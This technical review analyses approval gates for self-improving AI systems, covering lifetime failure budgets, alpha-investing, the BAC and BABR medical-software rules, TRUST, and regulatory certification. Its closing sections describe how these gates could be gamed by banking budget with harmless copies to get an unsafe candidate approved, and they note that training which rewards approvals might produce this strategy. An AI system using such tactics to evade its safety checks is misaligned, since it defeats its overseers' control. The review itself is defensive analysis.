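In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that approves changes to a self-improving system. Over all tests, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must sum to a finite number, which bounds the lifetime risk, and the probabilities of accepting a safe change must sum to infinity, so that the expected number of accepted changes has no limit. Scrivens proves that a large class of gates cannot meet both.

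These gates are classifiers that compute some features of a candidate, such as the size of its parameters, and accept it if the features fall in a certain region. Let α_k be the probability that the k-th gate accepts a random unsafe candidate, and let T_k, the gate's power, be the probability that it accepts a random safe one.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap. Any region where safe candidates occur with positive probability must also be one where unsafe candidates occur with positive probability. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how common a set of features is among safe candidates divided by how common it is among unsafe ones. The average of Lʳ over unsafe candidates must be finite for some sufficiently large r.

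T_k equals the average of L over unsafe candidates, with L set to zero outside the acceptance region. Hölder's inequality then gives

T_k ≤ C · α_k^(1 − 1/r)

where C is the r-th root of the average of Lʳ. If α_k is at most c/k^q, the right-hand side falls like 1/k^(q(1 − 1/r)), and these terms have a finite sum whenever r is greater than q/(q − 1). For the inverse-square schedule, q is 2, so any r above 2 is enough.

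The inequality also applies to a statistical safety test if every candidate gets the same amount of data, with the test data replacing the features. The model used earlier to compare schedules, in which a deserving candidate's z-statistic averages m and a useless one's averages zero, meets the conditions for every r. With m = 3 and δ = 0.05, the inverse-square schedule yields about 86 approvals over an infinite sequence, even if every candidate deserves approval.

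The proof covers only power laws. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate might meet both conditions with levels proportional to 1/(k·ln²k), but treats power laws as the case that matters in practice. An appendix extends the claim to every summable schedule, but its proof only bounds the sum of the first N powers by a constant times N^(1/r), which grows without limit. Statisticians do use schedules that decay more slowly than the power laws covered by the proof. In the z-statistic model, the expected number of approvals is infinite under Tian and Ramdas's logarithmic series for any positive m, and under Javanmard and Montanari's sequence if m is above about 0.71.

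The next table gives the expected number of correct approvals for m = 3 and δ = 0.05 when every candidate deserves approval.

| Schedule | First 100 tests | First 10,000 | First million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse square | 16 | 51 | 75 |
| Proportional to 1/((k+1)·ln²(k+1)) | 20 | 175 | 1,100 |
| Equal split over the number of tests shown | 39 | 780 | 10,000 |

Under the logarithmic series, approvals never stop, but by the millionth test only about one deserving candidate in 2,300 passes. Under the inverse-square series, only about one in 300,000 passes by then.

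For a known number of tests, Scrivens also shows that no schedule can yield more accepted changes than an equal split of the budget. With m = 1 and a million tests, that ceiling is about 87 accepted changes for a total budget of 1, which puts no limit on the lifetime risk, and about 8 for a budget of 0.05. With m = 3 and a budget of 0.05, it is the 10,000 in the table. How soon improvement slows therefore depends heavily on how well each test separates good candidates from bad ones.

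### What the companion experiments tested

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests such gates on simulated control tasks. In the main task, a neural network with 240 parameters steers a robot past three obstacles, and the candidates are random changes to its parameters. About 19% of the changes to a safe controller leave it safe. The gates predict safety from the parameters, without running the controller. Scrivens tested 18 gates, including random forests and a deep network that classified its training examples perfectly, and reports that none met both conditions.

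Almost all of the gates failed on risk because they kept accepting unsafe candidates at a roughly constant rate. One gate, trained once at the start, accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. Scrivens did not lower the gates' error rates along a summable schedule, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether such a schedule halts improvement. A single gate, retrained as data accumulated, stopped accepting candidates after step 42. But it had accepted an average of 2% of unsafe candidates and 1% of safe ones, so it probably stopped because it could not tell them apart.

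On three standard robot simulations, the features available to the gates differed between safe and unsafe candidates by an average of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which corresponds to an m below 0.1. An operator who runs the candidate can raise m by running it more often. Scrivens also generated artificial data with a separation of 2, where the best gate accepted 86% of safe candidates and 18.5% of unsafe ones. This gate also failed, because a constant error rate of 18.5% adds up to infinity over unlimited tests. Under Scrivens's own formula, however, a gate with a total budget of 1 could accept up to 95 of 500 safe candidates at the same separation.

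Scrivens proposes verification as an alternative to classifiers. The operator starts with a controller that is safe by a known margin and calculates how quickly its behaviour can change as its parameters change. Any candidate close enough to that controller must then be safe, so the gate accepts it without using any failure budget. On the robot task, this gate accepted all 500 candidates without an error, but Scrivens had made the changes about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged. With changes of the original size, the gate accepted none.

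Improvement can stall under verification too. The gate can accept an endless series of small changes around one controller without the controller getting much better, because in the theorem a safe change counts whether or not it improves anything. Scrivens therefore re-centres the accepted region on a newly checked controller from time to time. In one run with a simulated arm and obstacles, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten such rounds, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth.

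The guarantee also depends on calculating the rate of change correctly. Scrivens could prove a limit on this rate for networks with up to 17,408 parameters but used estimates in many experiments. In one of five runs with the arm and obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks. On a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, full checks with 10 test prompts found no violations. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed.

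### A limit on the number of approvals

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result that also covers the slow schedules. Take a candidate that really is better than the incumbent, and imagine running the same test on one with no gain. Suppose that no possible set of test data is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as for the imagined one, and that the same C holds for every test. Suppose also that the imagined candidate would pass the k-th test with probability at most α_k. The expected number of approvals over the system's lifetime, correct or false, is then at most Cδ. The proof takes two lines:

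P(k-th candidate passes, given the history) ≤ C · P(imagined candidate passes, given the history) ≤ C · α_k

E[number of approvals] ≤ C · E[α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …] ≤ Cδ

A count with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so approvals eventually stop. The tests need not be independent.

The first line is the limit of Scrivens's inequality as r goes to infinity. The exponent on α_k is then 1, so any summable schedule gives a finite total. The logarithmic series avoided a finite total in the z-statistic model because a normal distribution allows arbitrarily large likelihood ratios, which a fixed number of win-or-loss observations does not allow.

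Suppose each test uses 512 such observations. If a candidate with gain g wins w of them, the likelihood ratio is

(1 + g)ʷ · (1 − g)^(512 − w)

This cannot exceed 2⁵¹², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴. With δ = 0.05, the theorem therefore limits the expected number of approvals to about 7 × 10¹⁵². Wu and colleagues point out that this limit is far too large to predict when a real loop would stop.

The limit is so loose because C must cover the most extreme data possible. The ratio reaches 2⁵¹² only for a candidate that is certain to win every time. For a candidate with a gain of 0.1, the largest ratio is 1.1⁵¹², or about 1.6 × 10²¹, and reaching it takes 512 wins, when such a candidate typically wins about 282. Adding up the power of each test is more useful because it gives the expected number of approvals. If every candidate has a gain of 0.1 and the levels are 0.05/(k(k+1)), a normal approximation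 suggests that even the most powerful test would approve only about 13 candidates in total, about half of them among the first 100.

Wu and colleagues stress that their result does not apply to every loop with a lifetime budget. For example, it requires levels that sum to at most δ, but the fallback rule's levels can sum to more than δ during a run of approvals. It also requires a fixed limit on the strength of each test's evidence, and an operator can remove that limit by collecting more data.

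### Letting the data grow

Under the scaled inverse-square schedule with δ = 0.05,

ln(1/α_k) = ln(π²/(6δ)) + 2·ln k = 3.49 + 2·ln k

The sample-size formula depends on the level only through this logarithm, so the operator can keep power constant for a constant gain by increasing the sample size roughly in proportion to ln k. The table gives the number of pairs the Hoeffding test needs to detect a gain of 0.1 with 90% power.

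| Test | Level | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 2,290 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 3,810 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 5,160 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000030 | 6,450 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10,070 |

At a constant level of 0.05, each test would need 2,110 pairs. Under the lifetime limit, the hundredth test would need about two and a half times as many. Over 1,750 tests, a year at Composer's fastest pace, the limit would raise the total from about 3.7 million pairs to about 10.9 million.

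Neither halting result applies to such a loop. With n win-or-loss observations, the largest possible likelihood ratio is 2ⁿ. If n grows in proportion to ln k, 2ⁿ grows as a power of k and can outpace the fall in α_k, so no single C covers every test. As long as candidates with a gain of 0.1 keep arriving, at least 90% of them pass on average, however late they come.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* applies this idea to AI systems that analyse studies, for instance to decide whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. An analyst makes an error when it claims an effect that does not exist, and the aim is to keep its error rate at or below 5%. Before each new version is deployed, a validator runs it on freshly simulated studies with no true effect. A false approval means deploying a version whose error rate exceeds 4.52% in any simulated scenario. The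 lifetime failure budget is 0.005, of which 0.001 covers a standard reference analysis. The scaled inverse square spreads the other 0.004 over the updates.

The test data are simulated, so the operator can generate more whenever the level falls. The earlier figures of 1,414 studies per scenario at the first update and 4,050 at the thousandth apply to versions that never claim an effect where the reference analysis would not. Other versions need more. If a version's true error rate is one percentage point below the limit, the paper's general formula gives about 24,300 studies per scenario at the first update and 74,300 at the thousandth, for a power of 90% and up to 80 scenarios. The thousandth update still needs only about three times as many studies as the first.

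In the experiments, a language model proposed one update per round for ten rounds, in each of 20 runs for two kinds of analyst. One kind assessed whether drugs were equivalent, and the other evaluated new features of a shopping app. The validator never deployed a version above the 4.52% limit. The final versions had on average 82% and 96%, respectively, of the power reached by an idealised procedure that could estimate each version's true error rate and power. Without validation, error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. In the shopping example, 28 of the 30 rejected updates exceeded the limit, so the small test levels blocked few good updates.

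Ten rounds are too few to show how the method performs at the thousandth update, although the level had already fallen to a hundredth of its initial value by the tenth. The guarantee also covers only the simulated scenarios. On other scenarios, at least 666 of 690 error rates for the drug analyst were 5% or lower, and the highest was 5.8%. An operator who tests robots or medical treatments in the real world cannot produce more data as easily as one who runs simulations.

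### Three causes of stopping

A loop may stop approving candidates because its data are capped, because the gains have become too small, or because it has used up a budget meant for a fixed number of updates. A new schedule fully fixes only the last of these problems.

A data cap is common in practice, since many developers reuse one benchmark for every update. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, show how the smallest detectable gain then rises. Like Feng and colleagues, they tell the proposer only which candidates passed and divide the budget over all the histories that could have occurred. With K candidates per round, the budget for each comparison in round t, after p earlier approvals, is

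δ_{t,p} = δ / (t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · B · K^(p+1))

where B is the number of ways to choose p of the previous t − 1 rounds. Half of this goes to the test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect with n tasks is about √(2d·ln(2/δ_{t,p})/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results.

Suppose there are 2,000 tasks and eight candidates per round, δ is 0.05, and the two systems differ on 10% of tasks. The smallest detectable gain is then about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.3 in round 200 after three approvals. With 10,000 tasks, these figures fall to 1.2 and 2.8.

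Sun and colleagues tested several gates in a loop where a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning classifier. They ran each gate 30 times, for 200 rounds per run. One gate split a budget of 0.05 equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons. With 2,000 tasks, it approved an average of 1.3 changes per run and raised accuracy by 2.35 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, it approved an average of 6.5 changes and raised accuracy by 6.90 points, so more data removed most of the obstacle to improvement.

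A different schedule also helped. With only 2,000 tasks, Sun and colleagues' method gained 7.02 points from an average of 3.2 approvals, and neither gate made a false approval. Their method gave each first-round test a level of 0.00078, 25 times that of the equal split, and its levels stayed higher for six rounds if nothing passed. This front-loading probably explains part of the difference, because the starting classifier left room for large early gains. Under a data cap, a new schedule can move power to the tests where it matters most, but it cannot give every test high power. If the data are win-or-loss results, no summable schedule can keep approvals going forever.

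Shrinking gains are harder to overcome than shrinking test levels. If performance is a score between 0 and 1 on fixed tasks, the incumbent can improve by 0.1 at most ten times, so an endless series of improvements must have ever smaller gains. Suppose the gain starts at 0.1 and halves with each update. By the tenth update it is about 0.0002, and the Hoeffding test needs about 550 million pairs even at a level of 0.05, roughly 262,000 times as many as for the first update at the same level. The inverse-square schedule less than doubles this requirement, to about a billion.

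The image-classifier run by Wu and colleagues may have reached this point after a single approval. The second candidate would also have failed at a level of 0.05. It was only 0.04 percentage points better than the incumbent on 12,804 images held out for a final audit. The Hoeffding test would need almost 140 million pairs to confirm a gain that small at that level.

Gains need not shrink this way if candidates are tested only for safety. The AI analysts had to stay below a fixed error limit, and the thousandth version could do so by the same margin as the first. An operator who tests safety against a fixed standard, and judges improvement separately, can therefore keep the safety test practical even when improvements become small. But the lifetime guarantee then covers only safety, and some approved policies may perform worse than those they replace.

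A finite-horizon budget runs out because of its schedule. The operator can prevent this by dividing the budget over an endless series of tests from the start, or by spreading what remains over more tests before the last planned update. Once the whole budget is spent, a new schedule has nothing to divide. An alpha-investing loop that has run out of wealth is also stuck, because it needs an approval to earn more and has nothing left to spend on a test.

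## Whether approvals should pay for further risk

Alpha-investing limits the share of approvals that are unsafe and lets a successful loop keep testing indefinitely. The number of unsafe approvals it permits therefore grows with the number of good ones. Whether an operator should accept that depends on how much harm an unsafe approval does and whether good updates can make up for it.

### When good updates can offset a bad one

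Suppose 5% of a loop's approvals are false, which means 19 good approvals for every bad one. If all the approvals affect the same quantity, such as revenue, the loop produces a net gain as long as a bad approval loses less than 19 times what a good one gains. But if the good updates make a robot slightly faster and the bad one makes it injure people, the extra speed does not compensate anyone who gets hurt. The robot's operator therefore has reason to limit the probability of even one false approval.

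Refusing approval can also increase total loss. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system's failure rate has risen to 8% and a human fallback fails only 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback prevents seven failures per 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if using the fallback adds less loss than those seven failures would cause. In one simulation, a monitor that could switch to the fallback reduced failures from 100 to 84 but raised the total loss from 100 to 119, which a regulator who counted only failures would have called an improvement.

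In a policy loop, each approval replaces the previous policy, so an unsafe policy runs only until the next correct approval. If 5% of approvals are false and unsafe policies stay in use as long as safe ones on average, an unsafe policy is running about 5% of the time. That may be tolerable if the harm builds up slowly and the operator can undo it, but not if an unsafe policy could cause a disaster in a single day.

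An intermediate guarantee limits the probability that the share of false approvals ever reaches a chosen value. Robertson and colleagues describe rules that provide this guarantee and consider them most useful when tests are few or strongly correlated. If the chosen value is 10%, one error among the first ten approvals reaches it, so the rule acts as a lifetime failure budget for those ten approvals and becomes more lenient afterwards.

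### Gradual deterioration in medical software

The choice between these guarantees arises in medicine, where prediction software can improve as patient data accumulate. In 2019 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed and simulated such protocols in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

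They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They call an update acceptable relative to an older version if it is at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. This rule allows useful trade-offs, but it also allows both measures to decline slowly. Suppose each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, alternating which measure falls. Each version is acceptable relative to the one before, but both measures are 0.0125 lower than at the start after two updates and 0.05 lower after eight.

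Trial statisticians call this "bio-creep". It can happen even if no test errs, so when each candidate only has to match the incumbent, a budget for false approvals cannot prevent it. Feng and colleagues simulated this over 200 time points. A policy that tested each version against the latest approved one, at level 0.05, approved about nine updates on average, and both measures fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

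Their first remedy is to count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. In the example, the second update fails this standard because it is worse than the original on both measures. The expected bad approval count (BAC) is the average number of such approvals within a window of recent time points.

The rule that limits the BAC combines three methods, the first of which is gate-keeping. The rule compares a new version with the earlier approved versions from oldest to newest, runs each comparison at the full level, and stops at the first failure. A bad version can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so its chance of approval cannot exceed that one level. The rule also compares the new version with versions still under test, in case one of them is approved in the meantime.

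Each comparison is a group-sequential test, which spreads its level over several looks with a Pocock-type function. Across versions, the levels of the tests within the window may sum to at most α. Once a test drops out of the window, its level becomes available again. Feng and colleagues describe this as a form of alpha-investing in which wealth is returned after time passes rather than after a success.

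With an infinite window, the policy never recovers the significance level it spends. The BAC is then a lifetime failure budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals over the software's whole life, and therefore the probability of even one. Feng and colleagues consider this too strict in most cases and used a window of 15 time points with α = 0.2. Over 200 time points, that guarantee allows between two and three expected bad approvals.

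Their second rule, for bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR), allows more risk after each new benchmark, which is an approved version that has also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark on every measure. The rule limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and applies a similar limit to bad benchmarks. Each new benchmark adds another α to the levels the rule may use within the window. If every update raised or lowered performance by the same amount, a ratio of bad approvals below one half would mean that the current version is no worse than the first.

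Feng and colleagues ran each policy 50 times in several settings. The table gives the average sensitivity of the software in use.

| Policy | Slow deterioration | Alternating improvement and decline | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Test against latest version | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Test against original version | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
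| BAC rule | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR rule | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

Under the BAC and BABR rules, the average number of bad approvals in any window never exceeded 0.04. But when the developer retrained on more data, the two rules detected only about 83% of ill patients over the period, while approving everything detected 92%. When a developer's updates slowly deteriorate, however, approving everything eventually leaves useless software in use, and a regulator may not know beforehand which kind of developer is applying.

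Letting successes add to the failure budget made almost no difference in these simulations. The BABR rule's average sensitivity was at most 0.4 percentage points above the BAC rule's. One reason is that benchmarks were rare. In the retraining setting, the rule often found at most one per window, so it had little budget to use.

Both rules assume that patients and data sources stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, the BAC rule approved updates that lowered average specificity to 0.687, compared with 0.711 without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore limits the average loss instead of counting bad approvals. The software may decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, and the method keeps the average loss within a set margin of that fixed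 loss, provided the population changes only gradually. Good periods can still offset bad ones. For example, a limit of 0.15 on the average loss over 100 months allows 90 months at 0.10 and 10 at 0.60.

Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that their automatic rules cannot control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance. They suggest that human experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between. These reviews could limit how long a bad update stays in use, but they would not lower the probability of approving one between reviews.

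### TRUST and the falling price of a test

Gao and colleagues apply a proportional guarantee to agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools. Their method, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate. This is the false discovery rate, except that an approval counts as false only if it lowers the agent's average score by at least a tolerance ε.

TRUST starts with a budget q and spends part of it in every round. If c is the amount spent and R is the number of approvals so far, the test level is

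α_t = c · (R + 1)

up to a preset cap. In alpha-investing, an approval adds to the balance. Here the balance only falls, but each approval makes the next test cheaper. With q = 0.30, 30 rounds and equal spending, c is 0.01. The level is then 0.01 before the first approval, 0.06 after five approvals and 0.21 after twenty, if the cap allows it.

If a false approval happens after R earlier approvals, the final number of approvals is at least R + 1, so this error adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of false approvals. Given the history, the probability of this error is at most α_t, so its expected contribution is at most α_t/(R + 1), which equals c, the amount spent on the test. The amounts spent sum to at most q, so the expected final share of false approvals is also at most q. This argument doesn't require independent tests, whereas the false discovery rate guarantee of LORD++ does.

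A language model spreads the spending across rounds by raising or lowering c before each test, based on the proposed update and the record of earlier rounds. Poor adjustments can waste budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee. In one setting, the agent's final score was 44.9% with the adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on three benchmarks, two for question answering and one for programming. They ran every gate for 30 rounds, five times for each of the six pairings of model and benchmark, and allowed TRUST a false evolution rate of 30% with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The table shows averages of their results under a stricter standard, which counts an approved update as false if it did not improve the score. The two shared-budget gates come from Wu and colleagues.

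| Gate | Average gain, points | False approvals, average share | Largest decline, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE, constant level | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Shared budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Shared budget, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The shared-budget gates approved only three updates in 60 runs. Proportional guarantees may explain only part of the difference from TRUST, which also has an easier test because the shared-budget gates require evidence of an improvement. Gao and colleagues varied the budget, the tolerance, the correction for reused data and the language model's advice, but they do not report a version of TRUST whose levels ignore past approvals. The benefit of letting approvals add to the failure budget is therefore still unknown. PACE, where approvals add nothing to the budget, came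 within 2.4 points of TRUST.

Greedy acceptance did almost as well on average, although nearly half of its approvals were false. Many errors are tolerable on benchmarks like these, where a bad update lowers the score by a few points and a later update can recover them.

The average share of 2.8% also does not show how unevenly errors were spread across runs. The standard errors imply that 28 of TRUST's 30 runs had no false approvals by the strict standard. In one of the other two runs, half of the approvals were false, and in the other, a third were.

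TRUST is also open to bio-creep because it compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Five updates that each lost 9 points would add up to a 45-point loss, but none would count as a false evolution. Under the standard of Feng, Emerson and Simon, the second update would already be unacceptable because it would be 18 points below the original.

Finally, the guarantee depends on a guess about how much to allow for reused data. All 30 rounds draw on the same 200 validation examples, so candidates may come to fit them. TRUST makes its test stricter to allow for this, but Gao and colleagues cannot determine the right allowance from the data. In one setting, the strict share of false approvals was 23% with no allowance, 10% with their default and 0% with three times the default.

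### Certifying a deployed system again and again

deVadoss considers a regulator who certifies AI deployments. A certificate covers one frozen configuration and declares that its failure rate is below a limit. It lapses after a set period, or earlier if monitoring raises an alarm, and the firm must then pass a new audit. Each audit could wrongly certify an unacceptable system, so the regulator faces the same choice of schedule as the operator of a policy loop.

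In the simulation, a system underwent 24 certification audits of 400 tasks each, with a failure-rate limit of 5%. The system's true failure rate was 2% with probability 0.7 and otherwise exactly 5%, which just fails the standard. Over 5,000 repetitions, deVadoss compared halving the significance level at each audit, resetting it to 0.05 every time, and alpha-investing.

| Schedule | Sequences with any false certificate | Share of certificates that were false | Acceptable systems certified |
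|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Reset to 0.05 | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% |

deVadoss describes the result as a trade-off. Halving gives the strongest guarantee but starves the deployment, while alpha-investing keeps certification going under a guarantee on the share of false certificates.

But halving is an unusually weak baseline, because it uses about 94% of its budget on the first four tests. With the same audits and a budget of 0.05, the series δ/(k(k+1)) would certify about 35% of acceptable systems. An equal split over the 24 audits would certify 59%, and only about 1.2% of sequences would contain a false certificate. So much of the loss that deVadoss attributes to a lifetime guarantee comes from the choice of schedule.

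Alpha-investing also did slightly worse than resetting in every column. Its test level can rise above 0.05 after a run of certificates, which lets more unacceptable systems through, and can fall below 0.05 after refusals. Its advantage is that its guarantee holds however many unacceptable systems apply. With these audits, however, more than 5% of the certificates issued under resetting would be false only if nearly 60% of the systems were unacceptable.

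deVadoss suggests that the share of false certificates is "arguably the quantity a regulator cares about", but leaves the choice of error rate to policymakers. For a regulator who oversees thousands of modest deployments, some error is almost certain, so limiting the share is sensible. The argument is much weaker for a single system that could cause a catastrophe.

If every deployment has its own budget, a firm could also exploit this by splitting one deployment into several, each with a new budget. deVadoss would give each firm a single budget to divide among its deployments as it chooses. The regulator must then be able to tell which deployments belong to the same firm.

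### Buying a risky test with easy approvals

A rule that adds to the failure budget after each approval gives developers a reason to seek approvals they do not need. They could submit a series of trivially safe changes, then spend the added budget on a candidate that would otherwise face a strict test.

Whether this works depends on what the test requires. If a candidate must beat the incumbent, a copy with cosmetic changes offers no real gain, so it passes with probability at most the test level. But if a candidate only has to meet a safety standard or be no worse than the incumbent, a harmless copy can pass every time.

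Under alpha-investing with α = 0.05, twenty harmless copies would earn as much wealth as the twenty large improvements in the earlier example. A developer could stake nearly all of it on one test at a level of 0.5, which would give an unsafe candidate up to a 50% chance of approval. At Composer's fastest pace, earning enough wealth for this test would take about four days.

The evidence that developers would do this is indirect. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that manufacturers have changed medical products without improving them, to extend patents or hinder competitors. Training that rewards approvals might also produce the strategy without anyone intending it.

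LORD++ limits how much a developer can save up. The terms that set the level for any one test sum to at most α, so no level can exceed 0.05. But developers can still keep the levels high by alternating harmless copies with unsafe candidates. Under the series 1/(k(k+1)), each unsafe candidate would eventually be tested at a level of about 0.035, however many came before it. After 20 unsafe candidates, the chance of at least one false approval could be about 50%.

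Under the BABR rule, Feng, Emerson and Simon reward benchmarks instead of approvals because approvals are "easy to inflate artificially". A developer could alternate between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other, and every switch would count as an approval. This would earn no benchmarks, because neither version can keep beating the other. A developer could still divide one real improvement of 10 points into five steps of 2 points and collect five rewards. But by the earlier sample-size formula, each step would need 25 times as much data as the whole improvement, which makes this impractical where data are hard to collect.

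Cook and colleagues propose a rule that keeps expected wealth unchanged by each test, which would also remove the profit. If a candidate passes with probability P and the reward is ψ, the operator must deduct Pψ for the test, so a harmless copy that is certain to pass earns no net wealth. But a developer who wants to accumulate wealth has reason to make an easy test look difficult, which would lead the operator to underestimate P. Cook and colleagues also suggest capping the share of wealth that one test may stake. With a cap of 10%, a developer would need 200 harmless approvals, instead of 20, to fund the test at level 0.5.

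*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes two further remedies. The first is to weight approvals by importance when calculating the share that are false. If a cosmetic change has a weight of 0.05, twenty of them count as much as one ordinary update. Someone who can recognise a cosmetic change must set the weights before the test data arrive.

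The second remedy is to discount old approvals. If each round multiplies the value of past approvals by 0.9, an approval counts for 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.12 after twenty. Even a loop that approves a candidate every round never accumulates more than ten approvals' worth of credit. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) adapts LORD in this way, mainly to keep its test levels from shrinking toward zero during long stretches without a discovery.

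The same discount applies to false approvals, so mistakes count less toward this guarantee as they age. That suits a stream of alarms, where yesterday's false alarm hardly matters today. But in a policy loop, an unsafe policy approved long ago may still be running, or its successors may have inherited its fault.

An operator can avoid this incentive problem by using the fallback rule, which passes an approved update's level to the next test without adding new budget. With δ = 0.05 and the series δ/(k(k+1)), approving twenty harmless copies would raise the next test's level to 0.048, and one refusal would use up all of it. The probability of any false approval would stay at or below 0.05, whatever mix of easy and risky candidates a developer submitted.
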